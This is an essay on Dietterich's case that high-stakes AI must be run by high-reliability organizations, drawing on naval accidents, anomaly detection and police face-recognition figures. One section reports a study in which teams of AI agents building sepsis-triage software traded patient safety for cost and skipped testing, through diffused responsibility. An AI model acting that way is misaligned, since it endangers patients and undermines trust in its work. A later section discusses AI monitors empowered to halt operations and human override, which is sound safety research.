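# Thomas Dietterich's argument that high-risk AI needs high-reliability human organizations

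## What is a high-reliability organization, and why did Dietterich apply the idea to AI?

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. The usual examples are the crews of nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and the operators of some nuclear power plants. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study such organizations in the mid-1980s, and hospitals have since borrowed from their findings. In November 2018 the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich applied the idea to artificial intelligence in a three-page paper, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He argued that AI used where errors can be catastrophic is only as safe as the organization that runs it, so people and AI systems working together must be as reliable as an HRO.

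Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, is a pioneer of machine learning. He invented MAXQ, a method for learning a long task as a hierarchy of shorter ones. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence from 2014 to 2016.

### From robust software to robust organizations

The argument grew out of Dietterich's February 2016 presidential address, published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He asked how an AI system can stay safe when its model of the world is wrong or incomplete, and he collected eight technical ideas from research at the time. Four deal with "known unknowns", the things a system explicitly represents as uncertain, and four with "unknown unknowns", the things its model leaves out.

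One idea of the first kind is to plan for bad outcomes instead of average ones. A planner normally picks the plan with the highest expected reward, but it can instead maximize the expected reward across, say, the worst 10 percent of outcomes, a quantity called conditional value at risk. In Dietterich's example, this raised the average of the worst outcomes from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up some very good ones. Yinlam Chow and colleagues had proved that the resulting plan is also the best one against an adversary who can distort the model's probabilities within a fixed budget. Planning for bad outcomes therefore also gives some protection against errors in the planner's own model.

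Unknown unknowns are harder, as Dietterich's laboratory found when it trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 groups. The system did well on test images, but a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves, twigs and other species, and the system had to assign each of these to one of the 54 groups. When the researchers let it decline to answer at low confidence, it still rejected more than 20 percent of the insects that belonged to the 54 groups and accepted the same share of things that didn't.

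The address named five problems that a high-stakes system must withstand: operator errors, badly specified goals, cyberattack, mistakes in its model, and gaps in its model. Dietterich pursued only the last two. He did remark that with a person in the loop, as in robotic surgery, the system is "a joint human-computer agent", and he opposed the use of autonomous weapons until someone could guarantee the robustness of the human and the robot combined. The 2018 paper starts from the human side of the system, which he had set aside. It adds the organization around the operator as a source of failure, and it takes its model of success from sociology and management research, where researchers had debated catastrophic accidents for more than thirty years.

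### The dispute over normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow opened that argument with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow calls an accident normal if a system's complexity and tight coupling make it unavoidable in the long run. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw. When the system is also tightly coupled, trouble in one part spreads to the next before anybody can step in. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains why the combination is so bad. A tightly coupled system needs central authority, because a small mishap can quickly grow into a disaster, but a complex system needs decisions by people on the spot who understand it. An organization cannot fully meet both needs.

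A false alarm in 1979 shows the kind of event Perrow had in mind. American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began to prepare its retaliation. Data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. This was a near miss, an event that did no harm but would have if something small had gone differently. Perrow granted that better management reduces failures. But he wrote that for some systems it will never reduce them enough, and that society must then accept the risk, shut the system down or redesign it from the ground up (quoted in Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, 2018).

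Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organizations that were prone to failure but had not failed, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Their first three were the US Navy's Nimitz-class carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three found that they faced the same challenges. The group then relied on intensive case studies, because questionnaires are of little use when researchers don't yet know what to ask.

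Rochlin later listed what sets these organizations apart. They cannot easily trade safety for output. They are reluctant to learn their main task by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". They must also do their job, so an aircraft carrier that never launched an aircraft would not count as highly reliable, even with an excellent safety record.

### The five practices

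In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this research into five practices, and Dietterich took his list from them.

*Preoccupation with failure* starts from the belief that the system can fail in ways nobody has yet seen. Such failures are too rare to learn from directly, so members study every known failure and near miss, and they take a long period without problems as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. This works only if people report their own mistakes. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded all aircraft.

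*Reluctance to simplify interpretations* means keeping more than one interpretation of an event open. HROs hire people with unusual training, rotate them between jobs and hold adversarial reviews. Roberts reports that nuclear carriers use a "buddy system," in which a second crew member observes what the first one does. She classes this as redundancy, but it also lets a second person interpret the same event.

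*Sensitivity to operations* requires a small group that always has situational awareness, an accurate and current understanding of what the system and its surroundings are doing. Its members keep checking whether the known inputs explain the system's behavior or some other force is at work. They need a great deal of information for this. The carriers the Berkeley group studied used twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered telephones.

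*Commitment to resilience* means preparing for surprises that happen despite precautions. Teams practice combining familiar procedures in new ways and forming new groups at short notice. Seth Kaplan and Mary Waller, whose work Roberts summarizes, suggest using simulators to train teams to absorb new members quickly and to change their composition during a crisis.

The fifth practice is *under-specification of structures*. Any member of the organization can raise an alarm and stop the work. In hospitals that have adopted the idea, for example, any member of a surgical team can do so. Members also spread news of an anomaly, an observation that is improbable under the system's model of normal operation, throughout the organization in the hope of reaching someone who understands it. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed the practice "deference to expertise", the name Dietterich used in *What High-Reliability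 Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a talk in Canberra in August 2019.

This last practice is also the most direct answer to Perrow. Roberts describes organizations that follow the hierarchy in routine work but let the best-informed person decide, whatever their rank, when the pace picks up. An organization that can switch in this way does not need to be centralized and decentralized at once. But this works only if the switch comes in time and the right knowledge gets through, which did not happen in the Persian Gulf in July 1988.

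### What happened on the *Vincennes*

Dietterich came to high-reliability organizations through Scharre's book, which reviews existing autonomous weapons. In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), a version of the paper for general readers, he wrote that the Navy's Aegis cruisers interested him most. Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. It can fire on its own in some modes, but people supervise it and can cut the power to prevent a launch.

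On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft share. The airliner was 27 minutes late and did not answer the ship's radio warnings. About seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His team used the ship's tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second, and the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the recorded data with what the crew remembered.

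| | Aegis data | Crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly toward the ship |
| Transponder | Civilian code | Military code of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Off its route and in an attack profile |

The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of a single stray signal. An operator had set his receiver to the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the military code he picked up probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The crew then interpreted what they heard to fit what they expected. One petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending when his own console would have shown it climbing, which medical experts attributed to stress and "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised the captain on air threats told investigators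 that he passed the reports on without looking at his own console because he "had no reason to doubt them".

Dietterich's Canberra slides blame "AEGIS and crew" for mistaking the airliner for an attacker, but people made the identification, and the captain turned the firing key. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the sensor data were accurate and that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The case is therefore much better evidence for Dietterich's claim about organizations than for a machine's misjudgment, because the correct reading was available and nobody used it. One officer on the *Vincennes* suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, to no effect. Cox (2018), a Navy historian, adds in *The Fog of War* that the commander of the nearby frigate *Sides* had concluded that it was an airliner but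 kept this to himself because he assumed that the cruiser's superior radar gave its crew a better picture.

The design of the system still contributed. The large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended more work on the displays. Cox also describes confusion over track numbers, the labels the computer gives to aircraft. The captain asked about the airliner using an old number, which the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet that really was descending.

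*Machine Failing* uses the *Vincennes* as one of its cases and raises a broader objection. HRO research studies how a military organization operates a system already in service, but designers settle most safety questions years earlier, often with little input from future users. *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. On this view, the crew's habits were only the last of several causes. The objection has merit, though it extends Dietterich's argument more than it refutes it. He does ask for better interfaces and for systems whose behavior operators can predict, but the organization he describes is the one that operates the system, and he says little about the contractor or the procurement office.

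It is uncertain whether better teamwork would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted it, because even without the F-14 report the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain had very little time. General George Crist, who also reviewed the findings, thought the last false report that the plane was descending may have been pivotal. Dietterich relies on Scharre, who reports that the Navy afterward overhauled the training of Aegis crews and adopted many HRO practices. The paper gives no accident figures from before and after the change, so the case shows the harm of lacking these practices more clearly than the benefit of adopting them.

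### The argument in steps

Dietterich does not number his premises, but the paper comes down to these:

1. The more powerful a technology is, the more it magnifies design errors and human failures.
2. A human organization deploys every AI system.
3. Some organizations run hazardous technology and avoid catastrophe, and they do so through practices that others can learn.
4. Therefore, where errors can be catastrophic, the human-machine team (the people and AI systems that run an operation together, judged as one unit) must function as an HRO.

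The first three are empirical. Dietterich supports the first by comparing an angry man who has only his fists with the same man holding a machine gun. The comparison is persuasive about the size of the harm but doesn't show how often it occurs. In his 2016 address, he had said that self-driving cars could greatly reduce deaths from human error. The second was close to a truism in 2018. In Canberra he extended it to the future, saying that even very powerful AI systems will have a human team to set their goals and decide when to trust them.

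The argument depends most on the third premise, which claims that such organizations exist and that their practices explain their record. The second claim is harder to establish because the researchers chose organizations that they already believed to be reliable. Perrow could accept the first two premises, reject the third for the most complex systems, and conclude that some uses of AI should not go ahead under any management. Dietterich's conclusion also relies on an unstated assumption that practices developed among people will still work when some members of the team are machines.

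Dietterich draws three lessons from this conclusion. Designers should build AI systems that help the human-machine team carry out the five practices. Nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. AI systems should also monitor that organization for threats such as complacency and overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations when they detect such a threat.

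## What would an AI system have to do inside such an organization?

The first and third of these lessons concern the design of the machine, but Dietterich said little in 2018 about how to build it. In his 2019 Canberra talk, he turned the five practices into four engineering tasks: keep situational awareness, detect anomalies and near misses, explain them, and improvise a response.

### Situational awareness

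An AI system rarely observes the state of the world directly. It has sensor readings, often noisy and incomplete, from which it must infer the state. The standard method assigns a probability to every possible state and revises these probabilities in a cycle. When an observation *o* arrives, the system raises the probability of each state *s* that makes the observation likely:

P(s | o) ∝ P(o | s) × P(s)

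After choosing an action *a*, it predicts the next state *s′* by adding up all the ways of getting there:

P(s′ | o, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(s | o), summed over all states s

In an invented example, a pump's valve has a 1 percent chance of being stuck. A working valve gives a low-flow reading 1 percent of the time, and a stuck valve does so 90 percent of the time. A single low-flow reading raises the probability that the valve is stuck from 1 percent to 48 percent.

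The human members of a team also have beliefs about the situation, which can differ from the AI system's estimate of it. Dietterich wants the system to keep track of what its users know and tell them what they are missing. The users in turn need an accurate picture of the system's estimate. This is difficult with autopilots, for example, because they don't receive air traffic control's instructions, so the co-pilot must keep entering new waypoints. This work is heaviest in crowded skies, and it makes the co-pilot lose track of other things.

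Dietterich also uses the example of the US destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors. According to his slides, the crew thought a single slider controlled both engines when it controlled only one, and the ship turned into the path of an oncoming vessel.

The official investigations confirm the point about the slider, but the trouble began earlier. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered the sailor at the next console, the lee helmsman, to take over the speed. During the handover, somebody mistakenly transferred the steering as well. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that steering was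 available throughout. The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The lee helmsman pulled back one throttle, believing, according to The Diplomat (2017), that the two were linked. They weren't, and the starboard propeller shaft kept turning at the setting for 20 knots for another 68 seconds, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The destroyer swung left into the path of the tanker. The *McCain* had been overtaking the tanker in the same lane, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, so the tanker was not oncoming.

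No AI was involved, so the case is evidence about interfaces in general. A system that tracked the crew's beliefs could have announced that steering had moved to the next console, which the helmsman needed to know. But the crew could also have solved the problem without such help. The NTSB found that one press of an emergency button would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The board also found that the touch screens' design made the errors more likely, that the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control, and that nobody was supervising the lee helmsman. He was acutely tired, and Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* adds that he had come from a cruiser with a very different console. The board named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause. This supports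 Dietterich's view that the organization is part of the system, and it also means that a better interface would have fixed only part of the problem.

### Anomalies and near misses

A system that can predict the next state can also predict the next observation. It can therefore measure how surprising the actual observation is:

surprise = −log P(observation | past observations and actions)

In the pump example, the model assigns a probability of 98.1 percent to a normal reading and 1.9 percent to a low one. A reading's score is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a normal reading scores 0.02 and a low one scores 3.97. Each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 to the score. The system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

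Surprise is a poor guide to near misses, because an event can look ordinary and still have come close to disaster. Dietterich proposed a counterfactual test to detect them. The system goes back a few steps, slightly changes the state or the action, and works out what would have followed. If that outcome is far worse than the real one, the event was a near miss.

Dietterich gave an example in his April 2025 talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* Suppose a self-driving car must stay at least two meters from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car's sensors measure more than two meters, so its software records no problem, but the car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. No sensor recorded what would have happened without the jump, so the software needs a causal model to predict it. Near misses with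 known hazards are easier to detect. Designers can put a safety margin around each hazard and have the car report whenever it enters a margin or brakes or steers unusually hard.

### Explaining what happened

An anomaly score shows that something is odd but not why. A bank's software might flag a payment as unusually large for a customer who has just bought a house and is furnishing it. The software cannot connect the payment to the new house unless its model includes house purchases.

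Dietterich's main example comes from the Trans-Africa Hydro-Meteorological Observatory, a network of more than 500 automated weather stations, some of which have broken sensors. Temperature and humidity normally vary together, so an improbable pair of readings suggests that one of the two sensors has failed. But the pair alone doesn't show which. The software therefore scores the data in several ways:

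- each sensor's readings over a run of time steps
- the temperature and humidity readings at the same moment
- the gap between a station's reading and the value that neighboring stations predict

It then looks for the combination of working and broken sensors that best explains all the scores. If the pair is anomalous but the temperature series looks normal, the humidity sensor is probably broken.

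This works because each sensor is either working or broken, so the engineers could list the possible causes in advance. They can't list every possible cause of an accident. A valve may have stuck, the system may lack a sensor it needs, or somebody outside may be interfering, and the model may include none of these possibilities.

### Improvising a response

A system that has detected that part of its model is wrong still has to act. It could use the cautious planning described in Dietterich's 2016 address, which compares plans by their worst outcomes (conditional value at risk). Suppose there are two plans and ten equally likely cases. Plan A leads to a loss of 100 in one case and no loss in the other nine, while plan B always leads to a loss of 15. Plan A has the lower average loss, 10 compared with 15, but a cautious planner would choose plan B because its worst loss is much smaller.

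| | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten cases | 10 | 15 | A |
| Average over the worst two cases | 50 | 15 | B |

The example also shows why caution protects against a faulty model. Suppose the true probability of any case may be up to five times what the model assumes. The bad case for plan A could then have a probability of 50 percent instead of 10, and the plan's expected cost would be 50, the same as its average over the worst fifth. The user still has to decide how cautious to be. If the average covers the worst seven cases instead of the worst two, plan A comes out slightly ahead again, at 14.3 against 15.

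Cautious planning limits risk but doesn't produce new ideas. To produce them, Dietterich recommended planning in real time instead of following a fixed policy. The system plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, looks at the result and plans again. He also wanted people to take part through mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program edit the same plan. He cites MAPGEN, a planner of this kind from work on space missions. A user can have such a program plan everything or only selected goals. If the user moves an activity by hand, the program changes the rest of the plan as little as possible. People can drop a constraint or suggest something the program's designers never considered, while the program keeps checking the plan against the limits it has been given.

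### The grades of 2019, and what has changed

At the end of each half of the Canberra talk, Dietterich graded the state of research.

| Task | AI alone | Human-machine team |
|---|---|---|
| Keep situational awareness | A | C |
| Detect anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explain them | D | D |
| Improvise a response | F | D |

Adding people lowered the first two grades, and he blamed the C in situational awareness on poor interfaces and communication. People helped only with improvisation. He gave the same grades two years later in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021).

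Anomaly detection has since improved. A vision network trained to tell certain objects apart learns only the features it needs to do so, which may not distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one. Dietterich and Guyer showed this in 2022 with a network that had learned six classes of images. When they gave it images from four new classes, it represented some of them so much like familiar images that no detector could pick them out. Much larger models, trained on all the images their developers can find, have features for far more of the world. In April 2025 Dietterich called the detection methods mature but warned that none is guaranteed to catch all novelty. He described counterfactual near misses as "unstudied" and proposed them to his audience as a thesis topic.

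The evidence on explanation and improvisation now comes mostly from AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and calling other software. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks with a known solution, changed something the solution relied on, such as a resource or a tool's behavior, and checked that each task was still solvable. The agents did substantially worse on the altered tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but did not work out its cause or revise their strategy.

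*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment that supports this. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of recovery from tool failures, four models succeeded 10.9 percent of the time. That rose to 28.1 percent when each failed result came with a note saying what had gone wrong and which recovery tools were available. Diagnosis was therefore a good part of the difficulty, although the agents still failed most of the time when they were given it. A wrong response can also cause further damage, for example when an agent blindly repeats a failed command and makes the same change twice.

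Agents now recover from some failures without help, so an F for improvisation would be too harsh, but they are still far from what an HRO needs. Existing tests may also overstate their ability, since *When Tools Fail* (2026) points out that earlier work has paid little attention to failures of meaning, in which a tool appears to work but returns the wrong thing. The *McCain*'s throttle was a failure of this kind.

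Some repairs are safe enough for an AI system to make on its own. In 2025, Dietterich gave the modest examples of adding a newly discovered hazard to a car's route planner and preparing data to retrain the car's vision system.

### Who is in charge?

In an interview with Neumann for *AI Profiles* (2019), Dietterich doubted that this was the right question. Every member of a highly reliable team is responsible for the team's performance, and the AI system should know each member's expertise, including its own, so that the right one makes each decision. The team may therefore delegate an action to the AI system, but he thought moral responsibility for it stays with the human team leader.

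Developers now also build teams made up only of AI agents, and some researchers want to organize them like HROs. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, translate the five practices into rules for agents that write code. For reluctance to simplify, agents must run code before they commit a change. For resilience, a separate agent finds and fixes bugs. For deference to expertise, a subordinate agent may refuse an order from the head agent if the task is unsafe or it lacks the right tools. Their version of preoccupation with failure is less convincing because it gives the highest reward when the whole program runs and little or none for intermediate steps, which discards the information about near misses that HROs work hard to collect. Xian and colleagues did not test the proposal.

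An experimenter can give the same task to differently organized teams of AI agents and compare the results, whereas Berkeley's researchers had to study organizations they already believed to be reliable. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Aligning AI Teams*, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

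Teams usually chose less safely than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Testing one agent is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of the same agents will behave, which is good evidence for Dietterich's view that the team is what should be judged.

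The researchers then reorganized the teams. This table gives the gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, for all five models together.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
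| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety also failed to close the gap. A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, gave similar results with the one model that had a clear gap there. A team with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

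Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Differences in these behaviors account for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task but only 16 percent in the news task, where the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviors, so the percentages are weaker evidence than the gains in the table.

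The results support Dietterich's insistence on one leader with ultimate responsibility, although the leader here was a machine and nobody's moral responsibility was at stake. But they count against relying on the idea that every member is responsible, at least for teams of Claude agents. Human high-reliability organizations may do better with shared responsibility because their members train together for years and are praised for speaking up.

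### The power to halt

The third lesson goes beyond the four tasks by giving the AI system the power to halt operations. Dietterich wanted AI to detect complacency, overconfidence, and traits such as "bullheadedness, hubris, headstrong acts, and self-importance" in the human team. He expected better AI to make this possible but proposed no method.

False alarms are the first difficulty. Suppose a team breaks down dangerously in one shift out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 99 percent of these breakdowns but gives a false alarm in 1 percent of normal shifts. Over 1,000 shifts, it will stop work about eleven times, and about ten of those stops will be unnecessary. An organization that has to keep aircraft flying or the power on will find these stops expensive, and its members will be tempted to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

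A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed breakdowns. In his 2021 talk, Dietterich explained why it is hard to choose the right threshold. To limit false alarms to 1 percent, the designer needs only a record of normal operation and can set the threshold so that 1 percent of that record scores above it. Limiting missed alarms requires knowing how the dangerous cases would score, and nobody has labeled examples of failures they have never seen. His group found a way to limit missed alarms for new categories of objects, using unlabeled data that contains a known share of them. But if the new cases are ten times rarer, the method needs about a hundred times as much data, which makes it impractical for rare breakdowns in a team.

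Stopping can also be dangerous. A ship in a busy strait can slow down but not halt, and on the *McCain* the order to slow down made the turn worse because only one propeller shaft slowed. By 2019 Dietterich had a better rule, under which the AI system should abort the mission and switch to a safe backup plan if teamwork breaks down. Someone must have prepared that plan, and the crew must have practiced it.

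He had also narrowed what the monitor should look for to failures of communication and misunderstandings within the team. These are much more realistic to detect than hubris, as another collision shows. The destroyer *Fitzgerald* hit a container ship off Japan in June 2017, killing seven sailors. Eight minutes before the collision, according to the U.S. Navy, a junior officer recommended slowing down, and the officer in charge of the bridge replied that this would complicate the picture of nearby ships. That reply may have reflected bullheadedness or a reasonable judgment that turned out badly, and a machine could not have told which without working out the right decision itself. But the captain's standing orders required a report whenever another ship came within three nautical miles. The Navy's timeline lists five occasions between 23:50 and 01:08 when the bridge team made no such report,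 and software could have counted those omissions without judging anyone's character.

Dietterich also wanted AI systems to monitor their own behavior and to combine several different models, so that an error in one would not decide the outcome. Combining models helps only if they don't share blind spots. He doesn't say whether a person may overrule the system when it calls a halt. His view of responsibility suggests that the team leader should be able to, since it would be unfair to blame leaders for a decision they could not change. But the halt is meant to stop an overconfident leader, so an organization could require a second officer to agree before the leader overrides it, much as nuclear carriers already have one crew member observe another.

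## When should AI be kept out, and can reliability be judged in advance?

Dietterich's second lesson is his rule for deploying AI, which he words in two ways. In the body of the 2018 paper, he rules out AI where it is "impossible" for the surrounding organization to achieve high reliability. In the closing lines, he is much stricter and would allow it only in organizations that "maintain high reliability". Only the stricter wording would exclude an organization with bad habits that it could correct.

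Dietterich's example is police face recognition. South Wales Police used cameras at public events to compare passing faces with a watch list, and published the results of 15 deployments. Of the software's 2,685 alerts, 2,451 (91.3 percent) were false. He thought this was typical of face recognition and fraud detection. To catch everyone on the list, police must have the software flag even weak resemblances, and many innocent people weakly resemble someone on the list.

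### What the 91.3 percent measures

This figure, which Dietterich calls a false alarm rate, is the share of alerts that are false. A reader could mistake it for the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert, which can be very different because almost everybody in a crowd is innocent.

The largest deployment, at the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, shows the difference between the share of alerts that are false and the share of people wrongly flagged. Statewatch's *92% false positive rate for police facial recognition system* (2018) reports 170,000 visitors and 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false. So 93 percent of the alerts were false, but if the cameras scanned each visitor once, the software wrongly flagged only 1.4 percent of the visitors.

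The share of false alerts also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. With ten times as many and the same software, correct alerts would rise from 173 to 1,730 and the false share would fall to about 57 percent, but an innocent visitor's risk of a false alert would stay the same.

Police in Western Australia finished a five-month trial of live face recognition in October 2026, and the results vary depending on the measure used. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026).

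| | Cardiff final, 2017 | Western Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 170,000 (assumed) | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 2,470 | 292 |
| False alerts | 2,297 | 9 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 93% | 3.1% |
| Share of faces wrongly flagged | 1.4% | 0.00065% |

The Australian police quoted the smallest number as their error rate, and Civil Liberties Australia disputed the calculation. An officer deciding how much to trust an alert needs to know the 3.1 percent figure.

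Dietterich also writes, incorrectly, that the South Wales police "caught" 234 people with outstanding warrants. The Verge Today lists the 234 as "True Positives", which Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, explain were matches that the operator judged correct. The watch lists also included suspects without a warrant. The evaluation, which covers fewer deployments, reports 18 arrests between June 2017 and March 2018.

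An operator's approval was also weak evidence that an alert was correct. At three rugby games in early 2018, operators judged 22 alerts correct. Officers arrested five of the people flagged in these alerts but stopped seven others who had been wrongly identified, and most of the remaining outcomes are unclear. Operators were therefore wrong more often than right where the outcome is known, so the true share of false alerts may have been higher than 91.3 percent.

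### The van and the body camera

Dietterich did not know the force's procedures, but he could easily imagine it becoming highly reliable. It could have a person check every alarm, look for patterns in the alarms, and keep vetting its warrants and photographs.

According to the Cardiff evaluation, the police did much of this. At the 2017 final, 15 people on the watch list accounted for more than a quarter of the alerts. The photographs of 13 of them had been taken outside police custody and often showed a smile, a squint or a tilted head. The force then switched to good custody photographs, raised the similarity score that triggers an alert and installed a better algorithm. The share of alerts that operators judged correct rose from 3 percent at the final to 46 percent at the rugby matches.

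The force was still some way from being a high-reliability organization (HRO). Training for the first deployment was a basic session of about three hours. The software froze in dense crowds, and the officers who were supposed to stop people were often called away to other work. Operators recorded no clear decision for about a quarter of the alerts, and an organization preoccupied with failure would want those records.

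A lone officer facing someone who may be armed has none of the van's advantages, because nobody else is there to compare the photographs and the officer has no time to do it. A false alert could also make the officer expect violence from an innocent person and fire a shot that cannot be undone. Dietterich found it hard to imagine any organizational design that would let an officer in a firefight handle the technology properly.

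Both cases could involve identical software, but they differ in the time available, the help at hand and the chance to undo a mistake. A police chief can assess all of these before buying anything, so the lenient version of the rule works well when applied in advance, at least for extreme cases. But most police work doesn't involve a firefight, and a department could send the alerts to a colleague at the station instead of the officer on the street.

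### What has happened since 2018

Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, announced in June 2019 that it would not sell them with face matching. Its ethics board had found the technology "not yet reliable enough", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). In its report, hosted by the Policing Project, the board objected that the software performed poorly under real conditions and worse on women, young people and people of color. The board also warned that a false match could prime officers for a hostile encounter with an innocent person.

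The board reached the same conclusion as Dietterich, but mostly because it objected to the software's accuracy. That objection weakens as the software improves. Dietterich's objection is that an officer in a firefight has no time to check an alert, which will remain true however good the software gets. But better software would also produce fewer false alerts, and at some point even an unchecked alert might do more good than harm. Dietterich doesn't say where that point is.

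In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. About 50 officers took part, using watch lists of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or as escape risks and 724 with serious warrants, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Officers did not learn of matches on the street, because reviewers examined the results later at the station. A fault stopped the matching for a week, and police are expected to report on the trial before going further, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

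This design avoids the danger Dietterich described, but the trial therefore cannot show whether an officer can handle an alert during a confrontation. The Edmonton police hope the cameras will eventually warn officers of dangerous people nearby. That use would need a separate test.

Police facial recognition in South Wales now produces far fewer false alerts than it once did. Peskett (2025), in *Has using facial recognition to combat crime in south Wales*, counts more than 150 deployments and 93 arrests since 2017. False alerts led officers to intervene 21 times in both 2018 and 2019. By August 2025 the force had gone six years and more than 80 deployments without a false alert, and it had never made a wrongful arrest, according to Nation.Cymru's *Live facial recognition deployments see shoplifters and offenders wanted on warrant identified* (2025). These are the force's own figures, but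 they suggest Dietterich was right about what a police force could achieve.

However, an HRO must also do its job. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Facial recognition in your city centre* (2025) that a trial of semi-permanent cameras in central Cardiff scanned 160,000 faces and led to no arrests.

Evidence from other police work is less encouraging. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on retrospective face recognition, in which investigators search for a match to an image from a past crime. Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some made too few checks before acting, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. These investigators had far more time to check than an officer on the street.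 An organization that could check its alerts may still not do so, which is a good reason to prefer the strict version of the rule.

### Can anyone recognize a reliable organization beforehand?

Under the strict version, someone must judge whether an organization is highly reliable before it receives the technology. A long record without accidents doesn't settle this, because careless organizations can also be lucky. Suppose half of all organizations are careful, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and half are careless, with a 1 in 100 chance. After 20 years, 98 percent of the careful ones and 82 percent of the careless ones will have a clean record, so about 45 percent of the organizations with clean records will be careless.

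The original HRO studies have a related weakness. Without a comparison group, they could not show that less successful organizations did anything different.

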